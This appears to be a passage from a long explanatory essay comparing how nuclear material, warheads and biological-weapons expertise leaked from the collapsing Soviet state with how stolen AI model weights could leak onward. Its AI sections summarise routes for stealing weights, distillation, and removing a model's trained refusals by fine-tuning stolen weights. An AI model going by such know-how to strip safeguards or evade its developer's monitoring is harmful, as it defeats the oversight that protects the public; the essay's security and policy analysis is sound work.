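# How weapons capabilities escape from states through collapse, defection and rogue units, and what this means for stolen AI weights

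## What counts as a weapons capability leaking from a state?

A weapons capability leaks when it passes out of a state's control although the state's leaders never decided that it should. The capability may be a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or secret software for attacking computers. Fear of leakage peaked after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, when Western officials and analysts worried that thieves or unpaid guards would sell Soviet warheads and bomb material to terrorists or hostile governments. Journalists called the danger "loose nukes". South Africa caused similar worries on a smaller scale because it had secretly built a few nuclear bombs and run a chemical and biological weapons programme under apartheid. More recently, security researchers have turned their attention to the files that contain trained AI models. A foreign state could steal such a file from the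 company that made it, then lose control of it in the ways that states have lost control of other capabilities.

### The things a state can lose

A holding is anything a state has that provides a weapons capability. Four kinds have leaked before: finished weapons; weapons material, such as nerve agent or highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of the isotope U-235, though weapons usually use about 90%); people who know how to make weapons; and code, meaning the programs a military or intelligence service uses to break into or damage computers. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a newer kind. What an owner can do about a loss depends on whether it still has the holding and whether it can get back what was taken.

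| Holding | Does the owner go without? | Can the owner get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes | Yes, if someone finds the weapon before its use |
| Material | Yes for uranium, plutonium and chemical agents; hardly at all for a pathogen, which grows from a sample | Sometimes; small amounts are easy to hide |
| People | Partly: the state loses their work, but colleagues keep much of the same knowledge | The person may return; whatever he taught stays behind |
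| Code | No, a copy leaves the original in place | No, but a software maker can repair the flaw that the code exploits |
| Model weights | No, for the same reason | No |

A garrison can discover a missing warhead by counting, but the owner of a copied file may never learn of the copy. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who directs a centre at the American research institute RAND, described the intrusion through the software firm SolarWinds that began in 2019. Attackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put backdoors into 18,000 organisations, chose more than 200 of them to exploit, and had about 14 months inside before anyone caught them. Outsiders still do not fully know what the attackers copied.

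Knowledge is in one respect the easiest thing for a state to lose, because people carry it in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that some of the ideas behind an AI model can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from one look at a screen. Some weapons knowledge is much harder to pass on because it is tacit, a skill that people gain through practice and teamwork and that documents do not convey. Weights are at the opposite extreme from an idea that can be passed on in conversation, because they are a single large file. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the leading models at several terabytes, so getting one out is hard but possible.

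Once AI weights leak, though, the owner has less recourse than with any other weapons capability. Stolen code usually depends on a software flaw, so it tends to become less useful as the owners of vulnerable machines install the fix. No single fix protects against a general-purpose AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible. It is discussing models that developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to weights that a thief puts online.

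### Three routes, and one that does not count

A weapons capability can leak when the government that pays, guards and commands the people in charge of it collapses. Even loyal guards may be hungry or no longer know whose orders to follow. A person defects when they take secret knowledge to another state or group against the will of their own state. A rogue unit is a military, intelligence or scientific body that acts against its leadership's orders with a capability it holds. This can happen in an otherwise stable state. Outsiders can also steal from a stable state by burglary or hacking, as happened in some of the cyber cases.

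A sale or gift that the leadership orders doesn't count as leakage, even when the result looks the same to neighbouring states. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China's nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s as a matter of policy. The distinction affects how other states can respond. They can threaten, sanction or bargain with a government that chooses to sell. When weapons leak, the government itself may be an ally, since it wants to keep them just as much as other states want it to, and it may accept money and locks to help secure them.

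The line between a leak and a transfer the state authorised is easier to define than to apply to real cases. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, said on television in 2004 that his government had never authorised the transfers. If he told the truth, this was a rogue unit, but many analysts doubt him, and a government that had approved the sales would have good reason to blame a subordinate.

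### The chain from a leak to an attack

Before a leak kills anyone, four things have to happen. The holding must leave custody. Somebody must receive it. That recipient must be able to use it. And the recipient must want to use it. Written as probabilities, with the bar meaning "given that":

P(attack) = P(exit) × P(recipient | exit) × P(ability | recipient) × P(wish | ability)

If each of the four links held half the time, one exposed holding in sixteen would end in an attack. This is only an illustration of how the final risk can be low even when the first link is frightening. In practice, the links depend on one another. A soldier who steals uranium in the hope of selling it may not find a buyer, and any buyer he does find may be an undercover policeman. A group that sets out to get uranium is itself the recipient and already wants to use it, so the remaining questions are whether the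 uranium gets out of the state's control and whether the group is able to use it.

Copying raises the risk that someone will use a weapons capability. A file, unlike a warhead, can be in a hundred places at once, and only one of the hundred holders has to be both able and willing to use it. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being both, the risk is 1% with one holder and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, with a hundred.

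Nevo made a similar calculation about the first link. If fifty employees can read a model's weights and the company can be 98% sure of each, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, a little over a third. The 98% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that people betray their employers independently. Still, it shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows as more people get access, at a weapons institute as well as at an AI company.

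When no attack follows a leak, we can infer only that some step between the two failed. If stolen material never crossed the border, guards and detectors prevented the attack. If it crossed but the buyers could not build anything with it, they were stopped by the difficulty of the work, which would not protect against the theft of something easy to use. For each case below, we therefore need to find out which step failed.

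### What weights are, and what a thief gets with them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large calculation. Its designers choose the form of the calculation, called the architecture, and training on huge amounts of text and other data then determines the numbers inside it, called the weights. Training is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running the finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief therefore avoids nearly all the cost. Toner pointed out that the thief also doesn't need the research team or the months of work, and can go on to modify the model or build on it.

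RAND says a thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. The half-cent figure slightly understates the thief's expense because it covers only running costs, and a model of several terabytes needs a bank of specialised chips to run at all. A government can easily provide these, but a small group would have to rent them or use a shrunken version of the model.

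AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. Because customers normally use a model over the internet, on the company's own computers, the company can also monitor them and cut them off. These safeguards depend on the company having the only copy. The company can't monitor someone who runs the weights on his own machines, and he can remove the trained refusals by training the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) contrasts this with a jailbreak, a cleverly worded request that gets a model to misbehave for a while, because anyone with the weights can make a permanently unconstrained copy and pass it on. The developer can't fix this afterwards. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made this point about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. According to Axios'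 *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), he argues that the developer can no longer revoke access or update the guardrails after release.

### Who could steal weights, and who would want to kill with them

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to a company's AI weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources, with state operations in the top two and disgruntled employees and terrorists in the third. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for one or both of the top two classes. These estimates assume that the victim has the defences of an average technology company. As AI companies improve their security, the weaker attackers should be the first to fail.

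The capable thieves, then, are mostly states, and states have strong reasons not to cause mass deaths with what they steal. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on sabotage of AI systems, notes that a state caught hacking American companies damages its diplomatic relations and risks retaliation. The paper makes this point only about hacking, but the same reasoning should apply more strongly to mass killing, because others can strike a government's cities and an epidemic would reach its own population too. States do kill enormous numbers of people, in wars and within their own borders, but they seldom have a use for anonymous and indiscriminate slaughter. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, did want that, but a group like it would have little hope of breaking into a well-protected AI company.

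So the people able to cause mass death are mostly not the people who want to. A leak from a state that had stolen AI weights would give that ability to people who want to use it. Weights belong in the same discussion as Soviet uranium because the theft itself might only shift the balance of power between two governments, and the danger of mass death would come from a second, unplanned transfer.

A state would probably try to prevent that transfer. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists possible motives for theft, including misuse without guardrails, sale to another government and early access to an unreleased model. It argues that a state would be unlikely to publish stolen weights because the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by a hidden passphrase trained into it, and exposure would be damaging. This is sensible, but it covers only what a state's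 leadership would choose to do, and leakage happens without the leadership choosing it.

Two developments weaken the distinction between actors able to steal weights and actors willing to kill. First, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that fairly unsophisticated actors who rent a capable AI model can now run intrusions that used to take teams of experienced operators. If that continues, a violent group may not need a state to steal weights for it. Second, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, and anyone can download its weights. Banerjee concluded that stolen weights have little economic value if open models trail the best ones by only a couple of months.

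A related objection is that the next generation soon overtakes any stolen model. Nevo replied that an old model loses value in a race between countries, but one that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears. By the same reasoning, theft adds the most risk when the stolen model can do dangerous things that no open model can yet do.

### What the public record contains

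On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at the companies' model weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters dispatch, that Khanna thought theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, while theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity as a whole. In April two Republican senators had sent nine AI companies questions that included how they guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

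Legislators have to ask because little is public. Alper wrote that few cases of weight theft are known. In 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked: a Meta language model in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. No one has shown that a state was involved in either leak.

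Thieves have taken other things from the industry, and Toner listed three cases. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. A US court convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. None of these thefts is known to have included a frontier model's weights. It is unclear how reassuring that is, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

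Much of what politicians call theft in this field is distillation, in which the copier never touches the file of weights. He sends a model many questions through its ordinary commercial service and trains his own model on the answers. In the most detailed public account, which Toner summarised, Anthropic said that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, has called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, and RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes.

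Toner thinks distillation cannot steal a whole model, but lets the copier speed up or skip parts of training. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. However, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Public evidence does not settle the matter. Either way, a distilled model is a new model with new weights, and its owner decides what to do with it. When a Chinese company publishes those weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, it is choosing to release them, so this does not count as a leak.

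## What was lost from the Soviet nuclear complex after 1991?

Nobody has produced credible evidence that the Soviet Union or its successors ever lost a nuclear warhead, but bomb material has been stolen. Matthew Bunn's *Beyond Crises* (2013) counts about twenty well-documented cases in which thieves or smugglers obtained plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Most were discovered in the former Soviet Union or Central Europe, usually involving grams but in a few cases kilograms. The difference is partly that guards can count warheads, whereas factory workers weigh and process uranium and plutonium as metals and powders, and always lose a little along the way.

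### The runway at Baku

In a chapter for Sokolski and Tertrais's *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013), Nikolai Sokov, a specialist in Russian nuclear policy, describes three occasions between early 1990 and mid-1992 when the authorities could have lost control of nuclear weapons. The first came almost two years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

In January 1990 violence broke out in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. The Popular Front, a nationalist movement whose formal leaders did not control all its members, led the opposition to Soviet rule. The military kept nuclear weapons in the republic, and according to the journalists Leslie and Andrew Cockburn, a radical named Nimet Panakhov promised at a rally to take control of them.

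In the summer of 1991, a witness told Sokov, on condition of anonymity, what happened next at a military airfield near the city. At least three Tu-22M3 medium bombers arrived to carry warheads to Russia. As the loaded planes prepared to leave, a crowd of civilians, mostly women, children and old men, got through the perimeter and stood on the runway. Staff then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were driving towards the base, and felt certain that the men wanted the warheads. The captain of the lead bomber, who commanded the group, decided to frighten the crowd away with the plane's automatic cannon. The gunner first fired into the concrete close to the aircraft, then gradually raised the gun so that the line of fire moved towards the people. The witness said that the cannon dug a trench half a metre deep. The crowd scattered, and the bombers took off.

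A second person, from a different agency, confirmed the outline to Sokov that autumn, so the story rests on two unnamed people. In their account, nobody saw the armed men arrive, and people at the base guessed at their purpose. Other reports from the same weeks are even less reliable. The Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote that nationalists attacked a nuclear weapons unit near Baku and captured its commander, but that the unit held out because it had dug trenches in advance. The Cockburns described a 24-hour fight at a naval base that stored nuclear torpedoes. Sokov doubts that nuclear torpedoes were there, since the Soviet navy had no major enemy in the Caspian Sea, and he thinks the two reports may describe one incident. In his preface to the same book, Henry Sokolski also exaggerates the airfield story by writing that shots were fired at a Russian crowd that meant to rush the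 plane, during the collapse of the Soviet empire. In Sokov's account, the crowd was in Azerbaijan and stood in the plane's way, and the gunner fired at concrete.

Whatever happened, Sokov believes it set off a much larger evacuation. Through 1990 and probably into early 1991, the Soviet military pulled its tactical nuclear weapons (those built for use on or near a battlefield) out of nearly every republic outside Russia, almost entirely in secret. By the spring of 1991, as far as he can tell, they remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also hosted the long-range strategic weapons. When the union broke into fifteen states that December, eleven of them therefore had no nuclear weapons. The military sent the evacuated warheads mainly to central storage sites, which were better defended than the stores attached to military units. Because the evacuation was rushed, clerks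 kept poor records, planners chose sites that were close or had spare room, and some stores ended up holding more warheads than their safety limits allowed.

### Who held the launch devices in August 1991

In August 1991 a group that included the Soviet vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and head of the KGB, the secret service, tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted to save the Soviet Union by stopping a new treaty between its republics.

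Three portable consoles, called Chegets and better known as nuclear suitcases, connected the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to the launch system. Only the president's console could normally raise the alert level and, once the early-warning system had registered an attack, release the launch codes. The other two were for conferring with him. In case the president was dead or out of reach, the designers arranged for the power to authorise a launch to pass to the next level down if his console sent nothing for long enough after he had raised the alert.

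Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Black Sea, when the plotters cut off his communications at 4:32 pm on 18 August. The next day the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, sent a colonel to bring the president's console and its officers to Moscow, where somebody reportedly erased all the information on it. Gorbachev regained control on 21 August, after about 73 hours. Sokov argues that in the meantime the two military consoles had gained their full powers, which let their holders raise the alert and order retaliation if the warning system signalled an attack. It is unclear whether they could have launched without such a signal, because much about the system is still secret.

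The plotters did raise the alert for some hours on the morning of 19 August. A former submarine commander said that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines prepared to fire, including those tied up at the pier. At an air base near Khabarovsk in the far east, according to a navigator who served there, crews received envelopes with arming codes and targets while specialists loaded nuclear weapons onto the aircraft, for the first time he could remember. Sokov takes this as proof that the plotters could bypass commanders who opposed them, including the air force chief, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, who had openly refused their orders. His source for the Khabarovsk story is a 2011 blog post, which is too weak to prove this, but the design of the system also supports his conclusion.

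No warhead left military custody in those three days, but the Soviet commander in chief lost control of the arsenal to his own subordinates, which makes this a rogue-unit case at the top of a state. It took only three officials working together, one to isolate the Soviet president and two to take over the consoles. The government soon moved the president's bodyguards out of the KGB, and in December Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, moved government communications out too. As far as Sokov knows, nobody changed the launch system itself.

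### Four heirs to one arsenal

When the union dissolved, Gorbachev handed his nuclear console to Yeltsin, but the warheads were in four countries, and for months it was uncertain whose orders the officers in charge of them should obey. The strategic forces formally belonged to a joint command of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, which answered to four heads of state on nuclear weapons, but Sokov writes that in practice it answered to nobody. The four leaders had a special telephone for consulting each other before any launch. Stanislav Shushkevich, then the leader of Belarus, later said that they had used it once, as a test.

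The tactical weapons moved first. Ukraine interrupted their withdrawal on 23 February 1992, complaining that Russia would not let it watch the weapons' destruction. In March the two governments agreed that both would check every warhead's serial number against the logs in Moscow, and the last tactical weapons left Ukraine in May. Sokov notes the irony that, because of this mistrust, the records were better than those Russia had for the weapons from Belarus and Kazakhstan.

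The strategic weapons took longer to return to Russia, and shipments from the three republics went on until 1996. By the end of April the officers of all the strategic units in Ukraine had sworn allegiance to the new state, and in May so did the staff of two warhead stores at air bases. That gave Ukraine physical control of some nuclear warheads, though not the codes to arm them. Sokov hesitates to call this a loss of control, because the weapons ended up with a recognised state. By the strict definition it was a leak, since Moscow had not decided to hand them over, but the recipient was a government that other governments could bargain with. Ukraine's military analysts had already studied whether to keep the weapons. Russian rocket experts thought that Ukraine could take operational control in nine months, but the Ukrainian study advised against it because the country would have had to build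 and pay for an industry to maintain them. The United States also firmly opposed the idea.

During this period, the men guarding the warheads changed their oaths of loyalty but did not sell the warheads. Sokov thinks the guards' motivation is the strongest defence in a political upheaval, and that the greatest threat to that motivation is the disappearance of the state they swore to serve. He also thinks the outcome was partly luck.

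### The suitcase bombs

In the autumn of 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council the year before, alleged that some of the army's portable nuclear devices were missing. While in office he had heard that Chechnya's separatist government had some, and he had set up a commission under his assistant, Vladimir Denisov, to count the army's devices. Lebed said it found 48 of 132. He later gave other totals, at one point saying there were between 100 and 500, but probably closer to 100. Denisov said the commission had located the devices that were already in Russia by 1991, but not those due to arrive from the other republics in 1992.

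This made the claim plausible, because it fitted the period when the withdrawal was most chaotic. It also suggested an innocent explanation, which Sokov favours, that officers had put warheads into the first store with room and had not done the paperwork, so the records did not match what was in the stores. In 2001 Igor Valynkin, who headed the defence ministry directorate in charge of nuclear weapons, said that Russia had eliminated all its portable devices. In 2004 Denisov announced that the commission had finished its inventory and matched the records to the weapons.

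Both assurances come from Russian officials, and no outsider has checked them. Denisov's carries more weight than Valynkin's, because he had led the count on which Lebed based the alarm and was withdrawing his own finding. Theft is also less worrying because portable devices have a short shelf life, so anyone who stole one in 1992 would have needed a weapons laboratory to refurbish it within a few years. Most worrying, nobody seems to have compared the records with the actual weapons until Lebed ordered it in 1996, so for about four years Russia could not have said with confidence whether any were missing.

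Valynkin also confirmed that terrorist teams had scouted Russian nuclear weapons stores in 2001, and the state newspaper reported that the teams had watched the trains that carried the weapons.

### A jar on a balcony

The Soviet system for protecting bomb material was designed to stop foreign spies and commandos. It was designed less to stop theft by employees, because they had nobody to sell to when they could not easily go abroad and the state controlled foreign trade. In 1992 Russia opened its borders and introduced a rudimentary market. Inflation reached an estimated 2,200% that year and wiped out the salaries and savings of the once-privileged workforce.

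Leonid Smirnov worked at Luch, a fuel-production plant in Podolsk, southwest of Moscow. He had read in the press that weapons-grade material could sell for a lot of money, and in the spring of 1992 he began taking home highly enriched uranium, 50 to 70 grams at a time. His colleagues often left him alone with it when they went out to smoke. The plant's accounts allowed for some natural loss in production, and Smirnov kept each theft within that allowance. Nobody searched employees at the gate, which had no radiation detector. He stored the uranium in a jar on the balcony of his flat, and by October he had about 1.5 kg. At that rate he must have stolen uranium between 21 and 30 times, and the plant never noticed.

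Smirnov had no buyer and only a vague idea of who might want the uranium. He was setting off for Moscow to look for a buyer when he ran into three friends at Podolsk station. Police arrived to arrest the friends for something unrelated, searched Smirnov too, and found the uranium by chance.

### The confirmed cases

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, listed 18 cases of theft or loss of HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2007 that governments had confirmed. Bunn reprinted the list. Three of the cases were accidents: someone in New Jersey threw away a package containing HEU, a Japanese power plant lost a detector, and contaminated scrap turned up at a German steel mill. The other 15 were deliberate theft or smuggling, and five of those involved less than a gram.

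Together the 15 cases add up to about 7.8 kg of HEU and 370 g of plutonium. Three seizures account for nearly 95% of the uranium:

- In March 1994 Russian authorities arrested a man in St Petersburg with 2.972 kg of HEU that he had stolen from a nuclear facility and intended to sell.
- In December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.73 kg, also meant for sale. Six months later Czech police picked up two much smaller samples, in Prague and České Budějovice, within two days.
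- In June 1995 Russian authorities arrested a man in Moscow with 1.7 kg from a nuclear facility, again for sale.

Almost all the plutonium came from one seizure, of 363.4 g at Munich airport on 10 August 1994. It was in a powder of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, and German authorities had confiscated a quarter-gram sample from the same affair 16 days earlier. German undercover agents had posed as the buyers, and a parliamentary inquiry later looked into whether the authorities had encouraged the smuggling. Bunn suggests that intelligence services should pose as buyers to find out how easily a terrorist could buy bomb material, but warns that this could create the impression of a market and so cause more thefts.

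Even if a single group had held everything on the list, it might not have had enough for a bomb. For comparison, US government accounts published from 1996 onwards showed 2.8 tons of plutonium and 3.2 tons of HEU as missing on paper. Bunn estimates that those six tons would be enough for hundreds of bombs, which implies 6 to 30 kg per bomb.

Later seizures were small, but the sellers claimed to have more. Georgian authorities caught a man at the border with about 170 g of HEU in 2003 and a group trying to sell 79.5 g in Tbilisi in 2006. Sokov sees reason to think that one of the 2006 samples came from a much larger batch that thieves had taken years earlier and hidden until they could find a buyer. In March 2010 Georgian agents seized another 18 g from smugglers who had crossed from Armenia.

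In June 2011 authorities in Moldova arrested six people who reportedly had 4.4 g of weapons-grade HEU. The group said it could supply nine kilograms for $31 million, and Moldovan officials believed that members still at large had one kilogram of uranium. Bunn judged this potentially the most serious case in years because there appeared to be a real buyer, who also escaped. The officials' estimate is safer to use than the group's, since the sellers had reason to exaggerate their stock.

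### Was it the crisis or the pay?

Bunn concludes from these cases that thieves have taken nuclear material but never nuclear weapons, and that they have not taken material in the midst of political turmoil. The first claim holds on the public evidence, but whether the second does depends on how broadly one defines "turmoil".

Bunn is right that none of the known thefts happened during turmoil, if turmoil means days like those in Baku or during the coup. But Smirnov began stealing when Russia and Ukraine were still quarrelling over warheads and the Russian government had not yet brought its own officers' political movement under control. Ten of the 15 deliberate cases on the IAEA's list date from 1993 to 1995, including all of the kilogram seizures, and only five from the next twelve years. Two thefts from Russian naval facilities in 1993, which the list omits, fall in the same period. The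 fall of the Soviet Union probably contributed to these thefts.

Still, Smirnov stole because his pay had become nearly worthless and he thought uranium was valuable, not because the state was in dispute. Podolsk is in Russia, where hardly anyone contested Yeltsin's authority. The best-documented thefts were from Russian plants and naval stores. If confusion over who was in charge had caused them, the worst losses should have been in Ukraine, where officers could choose which government to obey. Sokov takes political upheaval more seriously than Bunn does, but agrees with him on this point. He thinks Russia's control over material broke down because of the economic transition, while politics put its control over warheads at risk.

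Low pay cannot be the whole explanation either. In the 1960s, hundreds of kilograms of HEU seemed to be missing from NUMEC, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the balance of evidence suggests that senior managers stole a large amount and gave it to Israel. The United States was stable and rich, and the suspects were not hungry workers. At both NUMEC and Podolsk, the accounting was too loose to reveal a theft. Bunn therefore blames complacency above all, the belief that nobody would try to steal the material and that existing measures would stop anyone who did.

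Most likely, loose accounting made theft possible everywhere, the political collapse opened the borders and caused the economic collapse, and the economic collapse gave thousands of insiders a motive at the same time. The risk of theft outlasted the other dangers. The coup was over in three days and the struggle over Ukraine's warheads peaked within months, but stealing uranium stayed easy for years, until Russia rebuilt its controls with foreign money and equipment. Material that thieves hid in that time may still be for sale.

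### What seizures cannot show

Police records cover only the thieves who were caught. If each theft had a probability p of being discovered, c known thefts imply a likely total of c ÷ p. With Bunn's twenty cases, a one-in-two chance of discovery would mean about twenty more undiscovered thefts, and a one-in-five chance would mean about eighty. Nobody knows p, and it surely varies between thieves. Smirnov looked for a customer, which is the riskiest thing a seller can do. A thief who stole to order, delivered once and kept quiet would be much harder to catch, so the known cases probably make the trade look more amateurish than it was. The factories' own accounts can't show how many thefts went undiscovered, since Smirnov's left no trace in them.

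The IAEA's *ITDB Factsheet 2018* (2018) acknowledges that some of the material police seized appeared to be samples from larger, unsecured stocks. Its list also depends on governments' willingness to confirm cases. Bunn found strong evidence for several thefts that governments had never confirmed, including Smirnov's, for which there was a confession. He says the US government's classified records include a significant number of further cases.

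Even the official count differs between publications. An IAEA summary covering 1993 to 2004 listed 18 confirmed trafficking incidents involving HEU or plutonium, and the next year's edition listed 16 for a period one year longer. The IAEA's *ITDB Factsheet 2019* (2019) lists 12 HEU cases and two plutonium cases for 1993 to 2018, excluding neutron sources and smoke detectors that contain plutonium. The agency presumably reclassified incidents rather than finding that they never happened, but a reader comparing only the totals might think the problem had shrunk.

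Governments reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's database between 1993 and the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency says 359 of them were connected with trafficking or malicious use, or were likely to be. It considers a connection unlikely for 3,147 and cannot tell for the other 1,120. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before. The agency attributes the increase to late reports of older events. Incidents involving nuclear material have continued to decline.

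Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 of the total. Almost 55% of them happened during authorised transport, and in more than 59% of those cases the material is still missing. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine, in equipment that thieves may want for its resale or scrap value. These sources could contaminate a place but could not cause a nuclear explosion.

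It is hard to say how many of the 359 trafficking cases involved material for a bomb, because the agency stopped publishing its itemised list of HEU and plutonium incidents after 2008. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gave the totals at the end of 2019 as 290 trafficking cases, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. Governments have added 69 cases since then.

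## Where did the Soviet biological weapons scientists go?

The Soviet Union also left behind tens of thousands of people who had worked on biological weapons. Most of those who lost their jobs stayed in Russia and found other work, and most of the few who emigrated went to the United States, Israel or Western Europe. Journalists reported in 1998 that at least five had gone to Iran. No public evidence connects any of the five to weapons work there. But nobody kept track of where the scientists went, so much less is known about them than about the warheads.

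### A weapons programme disguised as a drug company

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and at about the same time its leaders decided to build a much bigger programme based on genetic engineering. In 1973 they set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The defence ministry funded it and set its tasks. The cover worked because Biopreparat did some legitimate work on medicines and vaccines, and equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Its main institutes were Obolensk, near Moscow, which specialised in bacteria; Vector, in Siberia, which specialised in viruses; and a third in Leningrad. It also had a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could start mass production if war seemed likely.

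Writers often say that Biopreparat had about fifty sites, but that number seems to cover the whole non-military side of the programme. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) counts 47 sites, divided among several ministries, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat. Shalkovskyi's thesis on Russia's weapons scientists, *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon in the Field of Development* (2002), puts Biopreparat's own share at about 40. Tucker gives a total staff of 70,000, of whom 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives a total of 60,000. Both totals come from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, who defected in 1992.

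Outsiders depend on such witnesses because Russia still keeps the programme's documents secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions. Some of their later testimony came from what military scientists had told them at work or in casual conversation.

In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end. Obolensk's budget fell from about $25 million in 1991 to about $2.5 million in 1996, and it lost 54% of its staff. Vector lost about 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994. An institute at Golitsino, west of Moscow, that had developed diseases to destroy enemy crops shrank from 1,200 employees to 276. Staff who stayed were supposed to earn about $100 a month and often went unpaid.

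Institute directors tried to keep their best people by dismissing technicians and junior staff first. Obolensk kept nearly three quarters of its top scientists, and officials at six institutes that GAO auditors visited in December 1999 described the same policy. An official at the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave grants to former weapons scientists, told GAO that perhaps 5,000 senior scientists still posed a serious risk and that another 10,000 people had relevant skills.

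### How many left Russia?

Two writers give different versions of an estimate by Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, of how many former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated. Tucker reports about 300, while Shalkovskyi, a Ukrainian diplomat who wrote his master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reports about 3,000 for the years 1992 to 1995.

The smaller number is more likely, partly because of Shalkovskyi's other figures. He says that more than 60% of Russia's chemical and biological weapons scientists left their institutes in the 1990s, and that more than 90% of those who left stayed in the country. If the same percentages applied to Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers, about 5,400 left their institutes and roughly 540 left Russia. A figure of 3,000 would mean that a third of Biopreparat's scientific staff emigrated, and no one has described anything like that. One of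 the two authors, or a source between them, probably misplaced a zero.

Other evidence suggests that the drain was small. Schweitzer's *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), published by the US National Academies' press, estimates that over 95% of Russian researchers looking for a new profession stayed in Russia. The book covers all the sciences, so the figure may not hold for weapons specialists, whom the security service could still stop from travelling. Shalkovskyi found that most emigrants from the weapons institutes went to the West and Israel, and that only about a fifth of the emigrants continued research in chemistry or biology. He concluded that the drain was real but very limited. His thesis relies on newspapers, journals and websites rather than a survey of the scientists, so he could not have counted anyone who left quietly.

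Temporary work abroad is harder to count. Official Russian statistics for 1996 showed 4,084 researchers of all kinds working abroad on contracts longer than three months. Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries whose activities worried Western governments, but the published figures group these countries under "other". Most of those several hundred may have had nothing to do with weapons, but his estimate is still much larger than the number of people journalists traced.

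Tucker thought so few went because most Russians did not want to leave their families and friends for a foreign culture, even for much more money. Schweitzer mentions loyalty to Russia, the weakness of biology in most of the countries to its south, and long-standing Russian wariness of Muslim countries. Scientists who hoped for Western grants had another reason to refuse, as the Iranian recruiters found.

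### Visitors from Tehran

The most detailed account of foreign recruitment is *Iranians, Bioweapons in Mind, Lure Needy Ex-Soviet Scientists*, published in the *New York Times* in December 1998. Miller and Broad (1998) interviewed more than a dozen former weapons scientists in Russia and Kazakhstan who said Iranians had contacted them. Typically, an Iranian scientist or a Russian colleague called or faxed to propose a visit. A delegation came and talked vaguely about scientific cooperation and large sums of money. Later it sent invitations to Tehran and made blunter requests. Offers reached $5,000 a month, fifty times the average salary.

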